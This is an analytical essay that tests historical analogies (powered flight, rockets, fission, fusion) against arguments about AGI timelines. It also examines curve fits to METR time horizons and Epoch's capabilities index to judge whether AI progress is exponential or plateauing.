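Newcomb also distrusted the reply that science had already produced many wonders. He thought this was a bad argument when people had long sought a particular wonder without success, because they almost never solved such problems without discovering something their predecessors had not imagined. People who doubt near-term AGI because seventy years of research have not produced it reason in much the same way. Newcomb's rule failed for flight, unless the light petrol engine counts as the unimagined discovery.

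### Langley's machine and the *New York Times*

Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896. He then built a version large enough for a person and launched it by catapult from a houseboat on the Potomac River. On 7 October 1903 it dropped into the water with his assistant, Charles Manly, on board. A second attempt on 8 December also failed. According to *Accidents to the Lebaudy and Langley Flying Machines*, a report from the time, the machine darted upward, plunged into the river and came out of the mud demolished, though Manly only got wet.

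Between the two attempts, and 69 days before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* published its editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The editorial supposed that a bird might need a thousand years to develop easy flight from rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if it started with no wings, and that mathematicians and mechanics might then achieve flight in one to ten million years. The whole piece is mocking and the figures are partly a joke, though people often quote that last range as a sober forecast. Still, it seriously argued that evolution had taken an immense time to make a bird, so engineers could not expect to do the same job quickly with worse materials.

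The editorial writer also made a reasonable guess about the cause of the accident. He assumed Langley's calculations were sound and the trouble came from turning them into wood and metal. Grand Prix Engines' *Note 28* likewise blames a weak structure rather than the engine. Langley's team blamed the launching gear. The National Air and Space Museum text in Shu-Aero's *Langley Aerodrome A* gives a broader reason, calling it a "grave error" to scale up the 1896 models, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized machine.

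Langley's failure gives critics of scaling in AI only limited support, although he too took a method that worked when small and made it bigger. He had one jump in size to get right and almost no chance to learn from it, while AI developers have enlarged their models many times and adjusted the design at each step.

### What the Wrights worked out

Wilbur and Orville Wright made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. As boys they had built ever larger copies of a toy helicopter and found to their surprise that the bigger ones flew worse, for the reason Newcomb later gave. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, explains that they identified control as the basic problem of flight. They practised on gliders, which need no engine, and dealt with the rest of the problem in this order:

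1. **Control.** The pilot could twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, and could tilt the nose with a movable surface at the front. In 1902 the brothers added a movable rudder, which let the pilot make controlled turns.
2. **Wings.** Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than published figures implied. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of up to 200 miniature wings.
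3. **Engine.** They wrote to manufacturers in late 1902 but did not wait for a good offer. Around Christmas they began to design their own engine, which the mechanic Charles Taylor helped them build.
4. **Propellers.** They treated a propeller as a wing that moves in a circle, and used their wind-tunnel data to work out its shape.

Engineers of the time calculated lift with the formula

L = k × S × V² × C

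Here L is lift in pounds, S is wing area in square feet, V is speed in miles per hour, and C depends on the shape and angle of the wing. The constant k represents the pressure of moving air. Engineers had used a value of about 0.005 since the eighteenth century, but the Wrights concluded that it was about 0.0033. Anyone who trusted the old figure would have overestimated lift by about 50%.

The Wright brothers' propellers show how knowledge can reduce the engine power needed. Modern tests suggest that the propellers converted roughly 75% of the engine's output into thrust, so a 12-horsepower engine delivered about nine useful horsepower. With 50% efficient propellers, the brothers would have needed an 18-horsepower engine for the same thrust.

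On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. A French rival, evidently the army officer Ferdinand Ferber, was unimpressed. He wrote in a letter, which Octave Chanute quoted in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, that his own machine was lighter, had slightly more wing area and "only 6 horsepower", so it ought to fly too. His comparison left out control of the aircraft.

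### Experts who denied that flight was near

The simplest use of this history is as a warning about experts. If Newcomb could be so wrong eight weeks before the event, confident dismissals of AGI may also be worth little. That is a fair reason to discount the dismissals, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near, because experts also dismiss things that never arrive. Newcomb himself gives the example of an expedition to Texas that Congress paid for in the 1890s to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. Scientists who correctly called the plan absurd faced ridicule.

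Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a denial should count:

odds after the denial = odds before × P(denial if near) / P(denial if not near)

Suppose experts dismiss 90% of the inventions that are about to arrive and 95% of those that aren't. Someone who gave an invention a 20% chance of arriving soon should lower that to about 19% after hearing experts dismiss it. The dismissal carries almost no information because experts would probably have made it either way. The comparison with past inventions also fits present-day AI badly, because many leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies say that AGI is close.

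Even Wilbur Wright, who knew more about the subject than Newcomb did, misjudged how close powered flight was. He recalled in 1908 that he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The failure of their 1901 glider had discouraged him, but it also led the brothers to wind tunnel experiments, and they flew about two years later. A setback just before a breakthrough can look the same as one in the middle of a long stall, so neither side of the AGI debate can infer much from how stuck a field feels.

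The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who often hears the Kelvin story, replies in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* that Kelvin could not have meant his denial of heavier-than-air flight literally, because he knew that birds were heavier than air. Brooks thinks Kelvin and others had lost hope after so many failures by machines that seemed to have enough lift and power, and had not understood that the machines lacked control. He believes human-level AI is missing "at least a hundred such things".

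Brooks's figure of a hundred is a judgment, since he doesn't list a hundred items. He describes two imaginary systems in detail, a robot that cares for an old man at home and a planner that designs a hospital's dialysis ward without having seen one before. Language models can now do parts of the planner's job, such as reading documents and explaining the reasons for a proposal. Helping a frail person out of bed is still far harder. The list has shortened since Brooks wrote, faster for desk work than for physical work.

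Brooks also concedes that Kelvin would have been roughly right about flight by human muscle. No aircraft powered by a cyclist completed a half-mile figure-eight course until 1977. The date of "human flight" therefore differs by 74 years depending on whether an engine is allowed, and forecasts of AGI similarly depend on how it is defined.

### Machines that do not copy birds

Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes, two AI researchers, draw a different lesson from the aeroplane. Early inventors tried to imitate birds, with flapping and feathers, and failed. The Wrights studied lift, stability and turning, and the principles they used apply to any wing, living or artificial. Ford and Hayes think the Turing test misdirected AI in the same way, by leading researchers to imitate human conversation. In their view, a machine could think in a different way from people.

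Ford and Hayes understate how much the Wrights took from nature. Wilbur had watched buzzards recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers' wing-twisting worked on the same principle. Brooks adds that engineers still study flying animals, and that aircraft still can't take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree. But Ford and Hayes are right about the main point, since it would be odd to insist that AGI needs neurons when an aeroplane does not need feathers.

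The comparison with flight is weak on the side of intelligence. Aerodynamics explains why a fixed wing can do the job of a flapping one. Ford and Hayes suggest that computation might do for thought what air does for wings, but nobody has a theory of intelligence that would let an engineer calculate whether a design will work, as the Wrights could with a wing.

### Engine power and bird muscle

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo used the comparison to argue about timing. He imagined a debate around 1900 in which one person lists everything that birds do and machines can't, such as soaring for hours and steering by feel, and concludes that flight is far off. The other replies that the key variable is an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that once engines match bird muscle, people should need only a few years to work out the details. Kokotajlo guessed that history would support the second speaker, then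 had an assistant collect data on engines. Power-to-weight ratios had been rising for a long time and reached the level of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew.

In the AI version, the key variables are a neural network's size and training time. The milestone is a network as large as the human brain, trained for the equivalent of a human lifetime. Kokotajlo says the precedent is only weak evidence that AGI will soon follow.

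Kokotajlo is more confident that the aeroplane analogy defeats the common objection that AGI must be hard to build because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. He answers that evolution produces complex and efficient designs whether or not simple ones would work. If a crude network ten times the size of a brain were enough for AGI, brains would still look as they do now. An objector therefore has to show both that AGI needs some particular property of the brain and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computation. That seems right, and it is fair to ask the same of any structural argument against current methods.

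The argument about dates is easier to test, because Langley had a far better engine than the Wrights did. According to Google Arts & Culture, it had the best power-to-weight ratio of any engine in the world until 1906. In the table, Langley's engine weighs 124 pounds alone and 207 pounds with flywheels, fuel tank, radiator, water and other accessories. The weight of the Wrights' engine comes from Grand Prix Engines, and the weight and wing area of their machine come from the letter Chanute quoted.

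| | Langley's machine | The Wrights' machine |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 52.4 horsepower | 12 horsepower |
| Engine weight | 124 to 207 lb | 170 lb |
| Horsepower per pound of engine | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Total weight | 830 lb | 746 lb |
| Horsepower per pound of total weight | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| Wing area | 1,040 square feet | 509 square feet |
| Result in 1903 | Fell into the river twice | Flew four times |

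Langley's machine failed even though it was far ahead of the Wrights' in power-to-weight ratio, the variable that is supposed to have determined success. Its engine had between 3.6 and 6 times the power-to-weight ratio of theirs, depending on which accessories one counts. The whole machine had about four times as much power per pound and nearly twice as much wing area per pound.

Kokotajlo had already answered a similar objection from a friend, who had read about the invention of flight and told him that the Wrights won through insight and rapid experiment. He replied that insight determined who invented the aeroplane, but the decade in which it was invented depended on engines. Langley's failure is compatible with this view, because a good engine can be necessary for flight without being sufficient.

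But the dates suggest that engines were good enough well before 1903. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's steam-driven machine briefly lifted off its track. It weighed about 8,000 pounds and had about 360 horsepower, nearly three times as much power per pound as the Wrights' machine. Hobbs quotes Wilbur Wright telling engineers in September 1901 that people already knew how to build light enough engines, and that several builders had made motors at half the weight per horsepower he needed. Hobbs puts those motors at nine pounds per horsepower, compared with 14 for the Wrights' own engine. Powered flight had to wait for good enough engines, but the nine-year gap between Maxim's test and the Wrights' flight was mainly due to a lack of control and good data on wings.

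Kokotajlo also argues that extra power reduces the need for ideas. If engines had been a hundred times as powerful for their weight, he says, crude designs would have worked, and someone would eventually have flown even without the Wrights. His example was a craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor at each tip. Readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity would not keep such a craft stable. He admitted the mistake and said that the example had contradicted his point, though he still thinks the point is sound. The mistake matters because stability is the problem that Langley and Maxim had not solved. More power would have helped inventors try more designs, but some would still have rolled over and crashed.

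One further objection to the comparison with AI is that power-to-weight is an obvious choice of key variable only in hindsight. At the time, Newcomb thought it was the strength of materials, Langley concentrated on the engine, and the Wrights chose control. Kokotajlo guessed before seeing the data, but he already knew how aeroplanes work. Another objection is that nobody has built AGI yet, so anyone who names computation as the key variable may be wrong, as Langley was about the engine.

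The other objection is that flight may be easier to achieve than intelligence. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved flight separately, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once. This is weak evidence that intelligence is harder, because crows and octopuses are clever and only distantly related to people, so evolution has made progress towards intelligence several times. It may have gone no further because large brains use too much energy to be worth having, a limit that matters less for a data centre.

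The proposed milestone for AI is also hard to date. On Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about three times as many. On the estimate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use, a brain performs 10^29 to 10^30 operations in that time, more than any known training run. GPT-3 was also about a thousand times smaller than a brain by Kokotajlo's count. People who expect AGI at parity can therefore argue either that AI reached parity years ago or that it has yet to do so.

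### Wings and rockets

Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares the AI research that began in 1956 to work on balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects deep learning to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which requires rockets and their different principles, however much engineers improve winged aircraft. Brooks calls this a more detailed version of the comparison with a ladder to the Moon.

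He also says that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how hard the problem will turn out to be even with the right method. The physics of rockets shows how much that can matter. A rocket's mass at launch, divided by its mass when the fuel is gone, must be

exp(v / e)

where v is the total speed it has to gain and e is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit from Earth takes about 9 km/s, allowing for losses, and the best chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. The ratio is then exp(2), or 7.4. On a planet of the same density but twice as wide, the speed needed for orbit doubles and the ratio becomes exp(4), or 55. On one four times as wide it is exp(8), or almost 3,000. The same technology goes from difficult to hopeless as one number changes, and nobody in 1800 could have calculated which case applied to Earth.

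Brooks admits that he held his belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit it. The analogy explains his view clearly but can't support it, because it assumes the disputed claim that AGI is on the Moon and not on the next continent. He acknowledges that he doesn't know how hard AGI will be or how long it will take. He is much more confident that deep learning won't reach it, but the essay gives no separate evidence for that claim.

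Even if the analogy holds, it is consistent with quite different dates. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the theory of spaceflight by rocket in 1903, a few months before the Wrights flew, and astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later. If deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 corresponds to the Wrights' flight, the same interval ends in 2078. The interval could be much shorter if AI speeds up research, since aeroplanes did little to speed up work on rockets. It could be much longer if nobody has yet written the equivalent of Tsiolkovsky's paper.

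A reader of the essay suggested that a journey to the Moon was the wrong comparison for Brooks to use. The space between Earth and the Moon is mostly empty, whereas many useful systems could be built between present AI and human-level AI, and each may teach researchers something about minds. The reader preferred a comparison with the history of organic chemistry. People once believed that only a vital force could make the substances found in living things, but chemists then made them one after another. If AI followed that pattern, there would be no single leap, and steady progress would be a better guide to how much remains to be done.

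### Bigger springs and faster aircraft

In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), Stuart Shieber used flight to explain why entries in a contest can improve steadily and still miss the goal. He was criticising the Loebner Prize, a yearly competition for the most human-like conversation program. In 1991, five of the ten judges took the winning program for a person, though it relied on tricks such as turning the judges' own sentences back on them. Its chosen subject was "whimsical conversation", so nonsense counted as on topic.

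Shieber imagines a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year to whoever gets highest. A clever man wins the first contest with springs on his shoes. Nobody has time to invent the wing before the next contest a year later, so everybody builds bigger springs. After 25 years, people have learned a good deal about anatomy and birds, but none of it helps anyone jump higher, and the head of the committee complains that there has been little progress.

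The story supports sceptics who think rising benchmark scores reflect improvements in methods that won't lead to general intelligence, much as the winning heights reflected better springs. Those heights would rise every year without helping anyone forecast the aeroplane. But the story also counts against inferring from poor scores that there is no progress. In 1994 Shieber thought AI was in roughly the same position as flight in the Renaissance. He thought that no direct test would show the important progress, and that a real Turing test was out of reach for a long time. Machines passed versions of it about thirty years later, using a method that few competitors in the early contests had used.

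Shieber also describes a successful prize, which Henry Kremer offered in 1959 for human-powered flight around a figure-eight course. Paul MacCready's team won the £5,000 prize in 1977 with no new basic science. Shieber concludes that a contest speeds up progress when the goal lies just beyond current technology. Whether benchmark scores are a good guide to AGI therefore depends on how far away AGI is, so the scores alone can't establish how close it is.

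The history of aircraft speed records is useful because it shows the whole curve. According to Astral Codex Ten, each type of engine improved until it neared its limit, and then a new type took over. Piston engines with propellers reached 755 km/h in 1939, and a jet set a record of 976 km/h in 1945. The Lockheed SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, a record that still stood fifty years later. Its engines worked partly like ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress the air.

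From 1939 to 1976, the air speed record doubled about every 17 years. Extending that trend to 2026 would have given about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit. That forecast would have been badly wrong, even though the trend had already continued through a complete change of engine.

Faster flight was physically possible when the record stopped rising. A pilot had flown the rocket-powered X-15 at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, but it did not qualify for the same record because it was launched from under a bomber's wing. Governments and airlines had little reason to pay for more speed, especially once satellites could take photographs and missiles could deliver warheads. Sceptics can fairly cite this as a case where a long trend ended for economic reasons. For AI to stall in the same way, customers would have to decide that present systems were good enough, but a company seems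 unlikely to refuse a cheaper and more capable worker for that reason. Investors seem more likely to halt progress by deciding that the next improvement costs too much.

### Fission and fusion

Nuclear physics supplies one precedent for each side. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and was annoyed by it. Soon afterwards he realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself. After 80 generations of doubling, there would be 2^80, or about 10^24, splits, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium.

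Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor nine years later, in December 1942. People who expect AGI soon like the story because Rutherford, the leading expert, dismissed the idea only a day or so before someone found a way to do it. Unlike Newcomb, though, Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which fired particles at atoms one at a time and used far more energy than they released.

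Accounts of this story pay less attention to Szilard's search for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He spent years trying the wrong ones and had nearly given up by late 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, who were not looking for a source of power, found that neutrons split uranium. The first reactor followed only four years later, because a government at war paid for the work and the remaining problems were mostly engineering. But nobody could have forecast the discovery itself by extending a trend, and if uranium had released fewer neutrons, it might not have led to a reactor.

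Controlled fusion has taken longer than predicted. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. One reader of Kokotajlo's argument offered fusion as a counterexample. An optimist could say that the key variables are temperature and pressure, that a known type of reactor can supply both, and that only stronger magnets are still needed, which sounds as sensible as the argument about engines.

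Fusion challenges extrapolation more than the early AI programs did, because physicists had a good measure of progress and knew the value they needed to reach. The measure is the product of the fuel's density, its temperature, and how long it holds its heat. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the best value achieved doubled roughly every two years and grew more than 10,000-fold. By then the leading machines were within a factor of a few of what a self-sustaining reaction needs. At that rate, two more doublings, or about four years, should have been nearly enough. Progress slowed sharply instead, because the next step required a far larger machine, and the international project to build one fell many years behind schedule.

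In December 2022, a fusion target released about 3.15 megajoules of energy after lasers delivered 2.05 to it, but the lasers had drawn about 300 from the grid. Seventy-one years after Bhabha's prediction, no power station runs on fusion.

### How often technology jumps

Hand-picked examples like these can't show what usually happens. To be more systematic, AI Impacts searched nearly 40 technological trends for sudden jumps. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten large, clear jumps of more than 100 years each, and several dozen that were smaller or less certain.

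Nuclear weapons are the most extreme jump. AI Impacts estimated that their increase in energy per kilogram over earlier explosives was equal to several thousand years of progress at the previous rate. Several of the other jumps happened because someone paid to build something enormous, such as the steamship *Great Eastern* or the George Washington Bridge in New York. The largest jump in the airspeed record, made by the British Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, was equal to 19 years of progress.

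The survey supports both the view that most trends are fairly smooth and the view that large jumps are possible. It can't provide a probability for AGI, partly because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, which makes jumps appear more common than they are. It also measures sudden gains on existing scales. The Wrights' first flight was slow and short, so it would hardly register as a jump in speed or distance, even though it was the breakthrough.

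### When a precedent counts as evidence

A precedent is relevant to AI if the cause of its outcome is also present in AI. Fusion stalled because each new machine cost billions and took a decade or more to build. AI developers train new models within months, so fusion's delay is a poor guide unless training runs become as slow and expensive as building reactors. The Wrights succeeded partly because gliders and a wind tunnel let them test ideas cheaply. They made hundreds of glides in the autumn of 1902 alone, while Langley had two launches. AI research shares that advantage for anything a researcher can measure quickly, but not for abilities that take months to show up, such as running a project well.

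The precedent also applies only if people can recognise the goal in advance. Everyone could see whether an aeroplane had stayed in the air, and physicists could calculate when a fusion reaction would sustain itself. There is no agreed calculation for AGI, so an observer can't tell whether a longer time horizon is like another doubling in a fusion reactor's performance, which did bring the goal closer, or like a higher jump on Shieber's springs.

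How someone chose the precedent also matters. Brooks found his after forming his opinion, and most people who tell the Kelvin story probably do the same. Kokotajlo did better by guessing the key variable before collecting the data, and he asked for a wider study of cases in which engineers tried to match something living things already do. The aeroplane is a single case, chosen because its story is famous, so it can't show whether machines usually arrive within a few years of matching biology on one simple measure. If a wider study found that they do, that would be real evidence for an early date.

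## Whether the measured curve is bending

Measurements of AI's own growth might show whether it is slowing, which precedents can't, but people who study growth curves have long disagreed about how to read such data. Ray Kurzweil thinks a succession of S-curves adds up to exponential growth, because a new curve starts whenever an old one flattens. Theodore Modis thinks the succession is itself one large S-curve, already near its middle.

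### Many S-curves or one

Each of Kurzweil's S-curves represents one paradigm, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. As evidence that new paradigms succeed old ones, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They spanned five paradigms: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and a sixth paradigm to follow.

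Computing kept getting cheaper, but not at an ever faster rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has recently grown 1.5-fold a year, doubling about every 20 months. The two figures measure speed somewhat differently, but hardware seems to have improved at a steady exponential rate or more slowly, while Kurzweil expected the growth rate itself to rise.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that a succession of S-curves has a limit too, because the small curves fit inside a larger one. He used a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, to argue that change in general had peaked in the mid-1990s. An exponential fitted to the list implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while his S-curve put the next one around 2033. Modis later counted none in those three years, in *Forecasting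 the Growth of Complexity and Change*, and took this as confirmation. But the choice of milestones is a matter of judgment, and a list that included deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 would give a different answer.

Modis's internet forecast, which put the ceiling for US use at about 72%, is easier to check because the figure is now about 92%. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), he declared the boom years over, with 68% of Americans online. He did allow for a new S-curve after roughly a decade of slow growth, but that means hardly any result could prove him wrong. It also brings him close to Kurzweil, who expected new curves all along.

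Modis himself gives good reasons to distrust a ceiling fitted early. World population from 1900 to 2009 follows an S-curve that is visibly levelling off. When he fitted the same kind of curve to population data for the past two thousand years, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

He also judged that an S-curve can be distinguished from an exponential once it has covered about 13% of the distance to its ceiling. A process that still looks exponential should therefore have at least a sevenfold increase left. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour time horizon, that would put the ceiling at 84 hours or more, about half a month of full-time work. But the rule assumes precise data. METR's margin of error for a single model is a factor of two or more, and a logistic curve at its inflection point is a factor of two below the exponential,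 so a model or two could be at the inflection point without anyone noticing.

### A bend in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, think the inflection point has already passed. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons, in minutes, of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a logistic curve in its original paper, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

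Ge and colleagues then built a second model to explain why growth could look exponential until recently and still be about to stop. It splits a model's time horizon into two parts and multiplies them:

horizon = c1 × base × (1 + c2 × reasoning)

Here c1 and c2 are constants. "Base" is what a language model can do without special training in reasoning, and it improves with more data, larger models and better curation. "Reasoning" is what that training adds, starting with OpenAI's o1, and is zero for models that haven't had the training. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability began to level off just as reasoning began to rise quickly, so the two together looked like one continuous exponential.

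The paper also contains a theorem about products of S-curves whose inflection points come at regular intervals. Suppose three curves each double every year at first, with inflection points in years 10, 20 and 30. Their product grows about eightfold a year until year 10, fourfold until year 20 and twofold until year 30. Then it flattens, because all three curves have leveled off. In general, the product keeps growing until the last curve levels off, but more slowly each time an earlier one does.

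This is Kurzweil's account without his assumption that another curve will arrive. Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast as a similar prediction that new breakthroughs will keep coming. They accept that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, and leave others to judge whether one as large as reasoning will follow.

The theorem fits the recent data less well than the general idea does. In a product of this kind, the doubling time can only get longer, because each curve's percentage growth falls from the start. METR's estimated doubling time has instead shortened, from about seven months over the whole series to 131 days for models since 2023. The fitted two-part model can produce such a speed-up because its reasoning term switches on in 2024, a switch the theorem leaves out.

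### Testing the ceiling

The paper does not give the simple logistic curve's ceiling, but one can work it out, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The inflection date, 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of OpenAI's o3 in April and xAI's Grok 4 in July. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 one of 109. The curve misses the data by only about five minutes on average, so its ceiling should be roughly 190 to 220 minutes, less than four hours.

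METR tested later models on a larger suite, which it expanded from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). The change raised o3's measured horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the low end of the ceiling by 29% and the high end by 55% gives about 240 to 340 minutes on the new suite. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original suite, minutes | New suite, minutes |
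|---|---|---|
| Ceiling implied by the logistic fit | 190 to 220 | 240 to 340 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 719 (about 320 to 3,960) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | – | at least 960 |

Opus 4.5 doesn't settle much, because its time horizon is above the ceiling on the original suite but inside the range on the new one, and its confidence intervals are very wide. Opus 4.6's time horizon is more than twice the highest version of the ceiling, 340 minutes, and only the very bottom of its confidence interval falls below that figure. Mythos Preview's is nearly three times as high as the same ceiling. Unless METR's measurements are badly wrong, the simple logistic curve had failed by 20 February 2026, when METR published the Opus 4.6 result, eleven days after the date on the preprint.

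The preprint's 15 models don't include Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its chart seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025. Without it, the series ends with a period of slow growth. From GPT-5 in August to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the horizon on the original suite rose from 138 to 173 minutes, or 25%, whereas a doubling time of seven months would have given about 40%. Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes. Including it would probably have moved the inflection point later and the ceiling higher.

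The two-part model has not failed in the same way. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so results from the spring can't refute the plateau it predicts.

### What a good fit can show

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error. For each curve, they squared the difference in minutes between the curve and METR's estimate for each AI model, then averaged the squares across models. The square root of that average gives a typical error in minutes.

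| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The logistic curve came out clearly ahead in a test that favoured it. Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so the best logistic fit can never be appreciably worse than the best exponential fit by the same measure. It would come out ahead even if the true growth were exponential with some random noise.

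Squaring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A curve that predicts twice GPT-4's horizon, which was 5.4 minutes on the original suite, adds about 29 to the total squared error. The same proportional error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 30,000. The fit therefore depends mostly on a few models from 2025 and hardly at all on the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so that a factor of two counts equally for every model. Someone who cares only about the next few models might reasonably prefer minutes, but then the evidence for a bend comes from only a few models.

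The bottom row of the table shows that the scores are of little use for comparing methods. A two-part model made of exponentials can match a single exponential by shrinking its reasoning term to almost nothing, so it should do at least as well as METR's curve, but its error is more than eight times as large. This is because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks and then scored them on something else.

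They acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that their models have more parameters than METR's, and say that the assumption that base and reasoning multiply needs much more work. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and offer no rigorous forecast of their own. They do establish that data up to November 2025 were compatible with a plateau. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, has a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", but its abstract makes the same limited case and calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

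The fit is first on Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten list of plateaus called too early, ahead of the forecasts for solar power and birth rates mentioned earlier. The solar forecasts are evidently from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Each edition treated the latest year's record installations as a peak, and the next year's were larger. South Korea's birth rate may finally have levelled off, but Chile's and Colombia's were still falling when he wrote. In all three cases the forecasters were right that the trend had to bend eventually, but they had no evidence about when and put the bend close to the time they were writing.

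### How the vertical axis changes the shape

Whether the curve appears to bend depends on how capability is measured. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line over time, with a steeper slope since 2024. METR's time horizons have risen exponentially over the same period, for many of the same models.

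The two measures come from almost the same formula. For the ECI, the share of a benchmark that a model gets right is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model scores 50% when C equals D, 73% when C is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results together, then rescales C so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

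METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. Epoch reports C itself, while METR converts its logarithm back into minutes. Steady gains in C therefore appear as a straight line on Epoch's chart and would appear as an exponential on METR's. GPT-5's ECI is 24 points, or 19%, higher than GPT-4's 125.8. Between the same two models, the time horizon grew 61-fold, from 3.5 to 214 minutes. This is 5.9 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about four ECI points.

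Earthquakes can be measured on a similar pair of scales, magnitude and energy. One step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a steady rise in magnitude is also an exponential rise in energy. Seismologists can choose the scale that suits their purpose because they know how energy relates to damage, but nobody knows how an ECI point or a minute of time horizon relates to general intelligence.

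Measuring progress on a linear scale of minutes gives odd results. The horizon rose from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, which would make one product update a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale seems closer to the truth, with 1.2 doublings for that update and 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case exponential growth in minutes reflects only steady progress in the difficulty of tasks AI can do. But employers pay for work by the hour, so minutes may be the better unit for economic value.

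Whether progress appears to be slowing can depend on the choice of axis. Suppose time horizons grow by eight hours a year from now on, from 12 hours to 20, 28 and 36. Plotted in hours, this growth is a straight line, but on a logarithmic axis the curve flattens because the annual growth rate falls from 67% to 40% and then 29%. Ge and colleagues conclude that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear", but linear growth would be a slowdown only relative to an exponential trend.

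However, a trend reaches month-long tasks on the same date whether it is plotted as a straight line on a logarithmic axis or as an exponential curve in minutes. People who argue about whether progress is "really" exponential are often disagreeing about units, and could still agree about when AI will do a month's work.

### Growth since 2024

Epoch's capabilities index (ECI) showed no sign of a bend by September 2026. In a data insight that month, Epoch AI estimated that frontier scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, scored 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. That is a gain of nearly 16 points a year. At four points per doubling, 14 points a year corresponds to time horizons that double every three and a half months. This conversion is crude because it relies on two models, but the result is within the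 range of METR's recent estimates.

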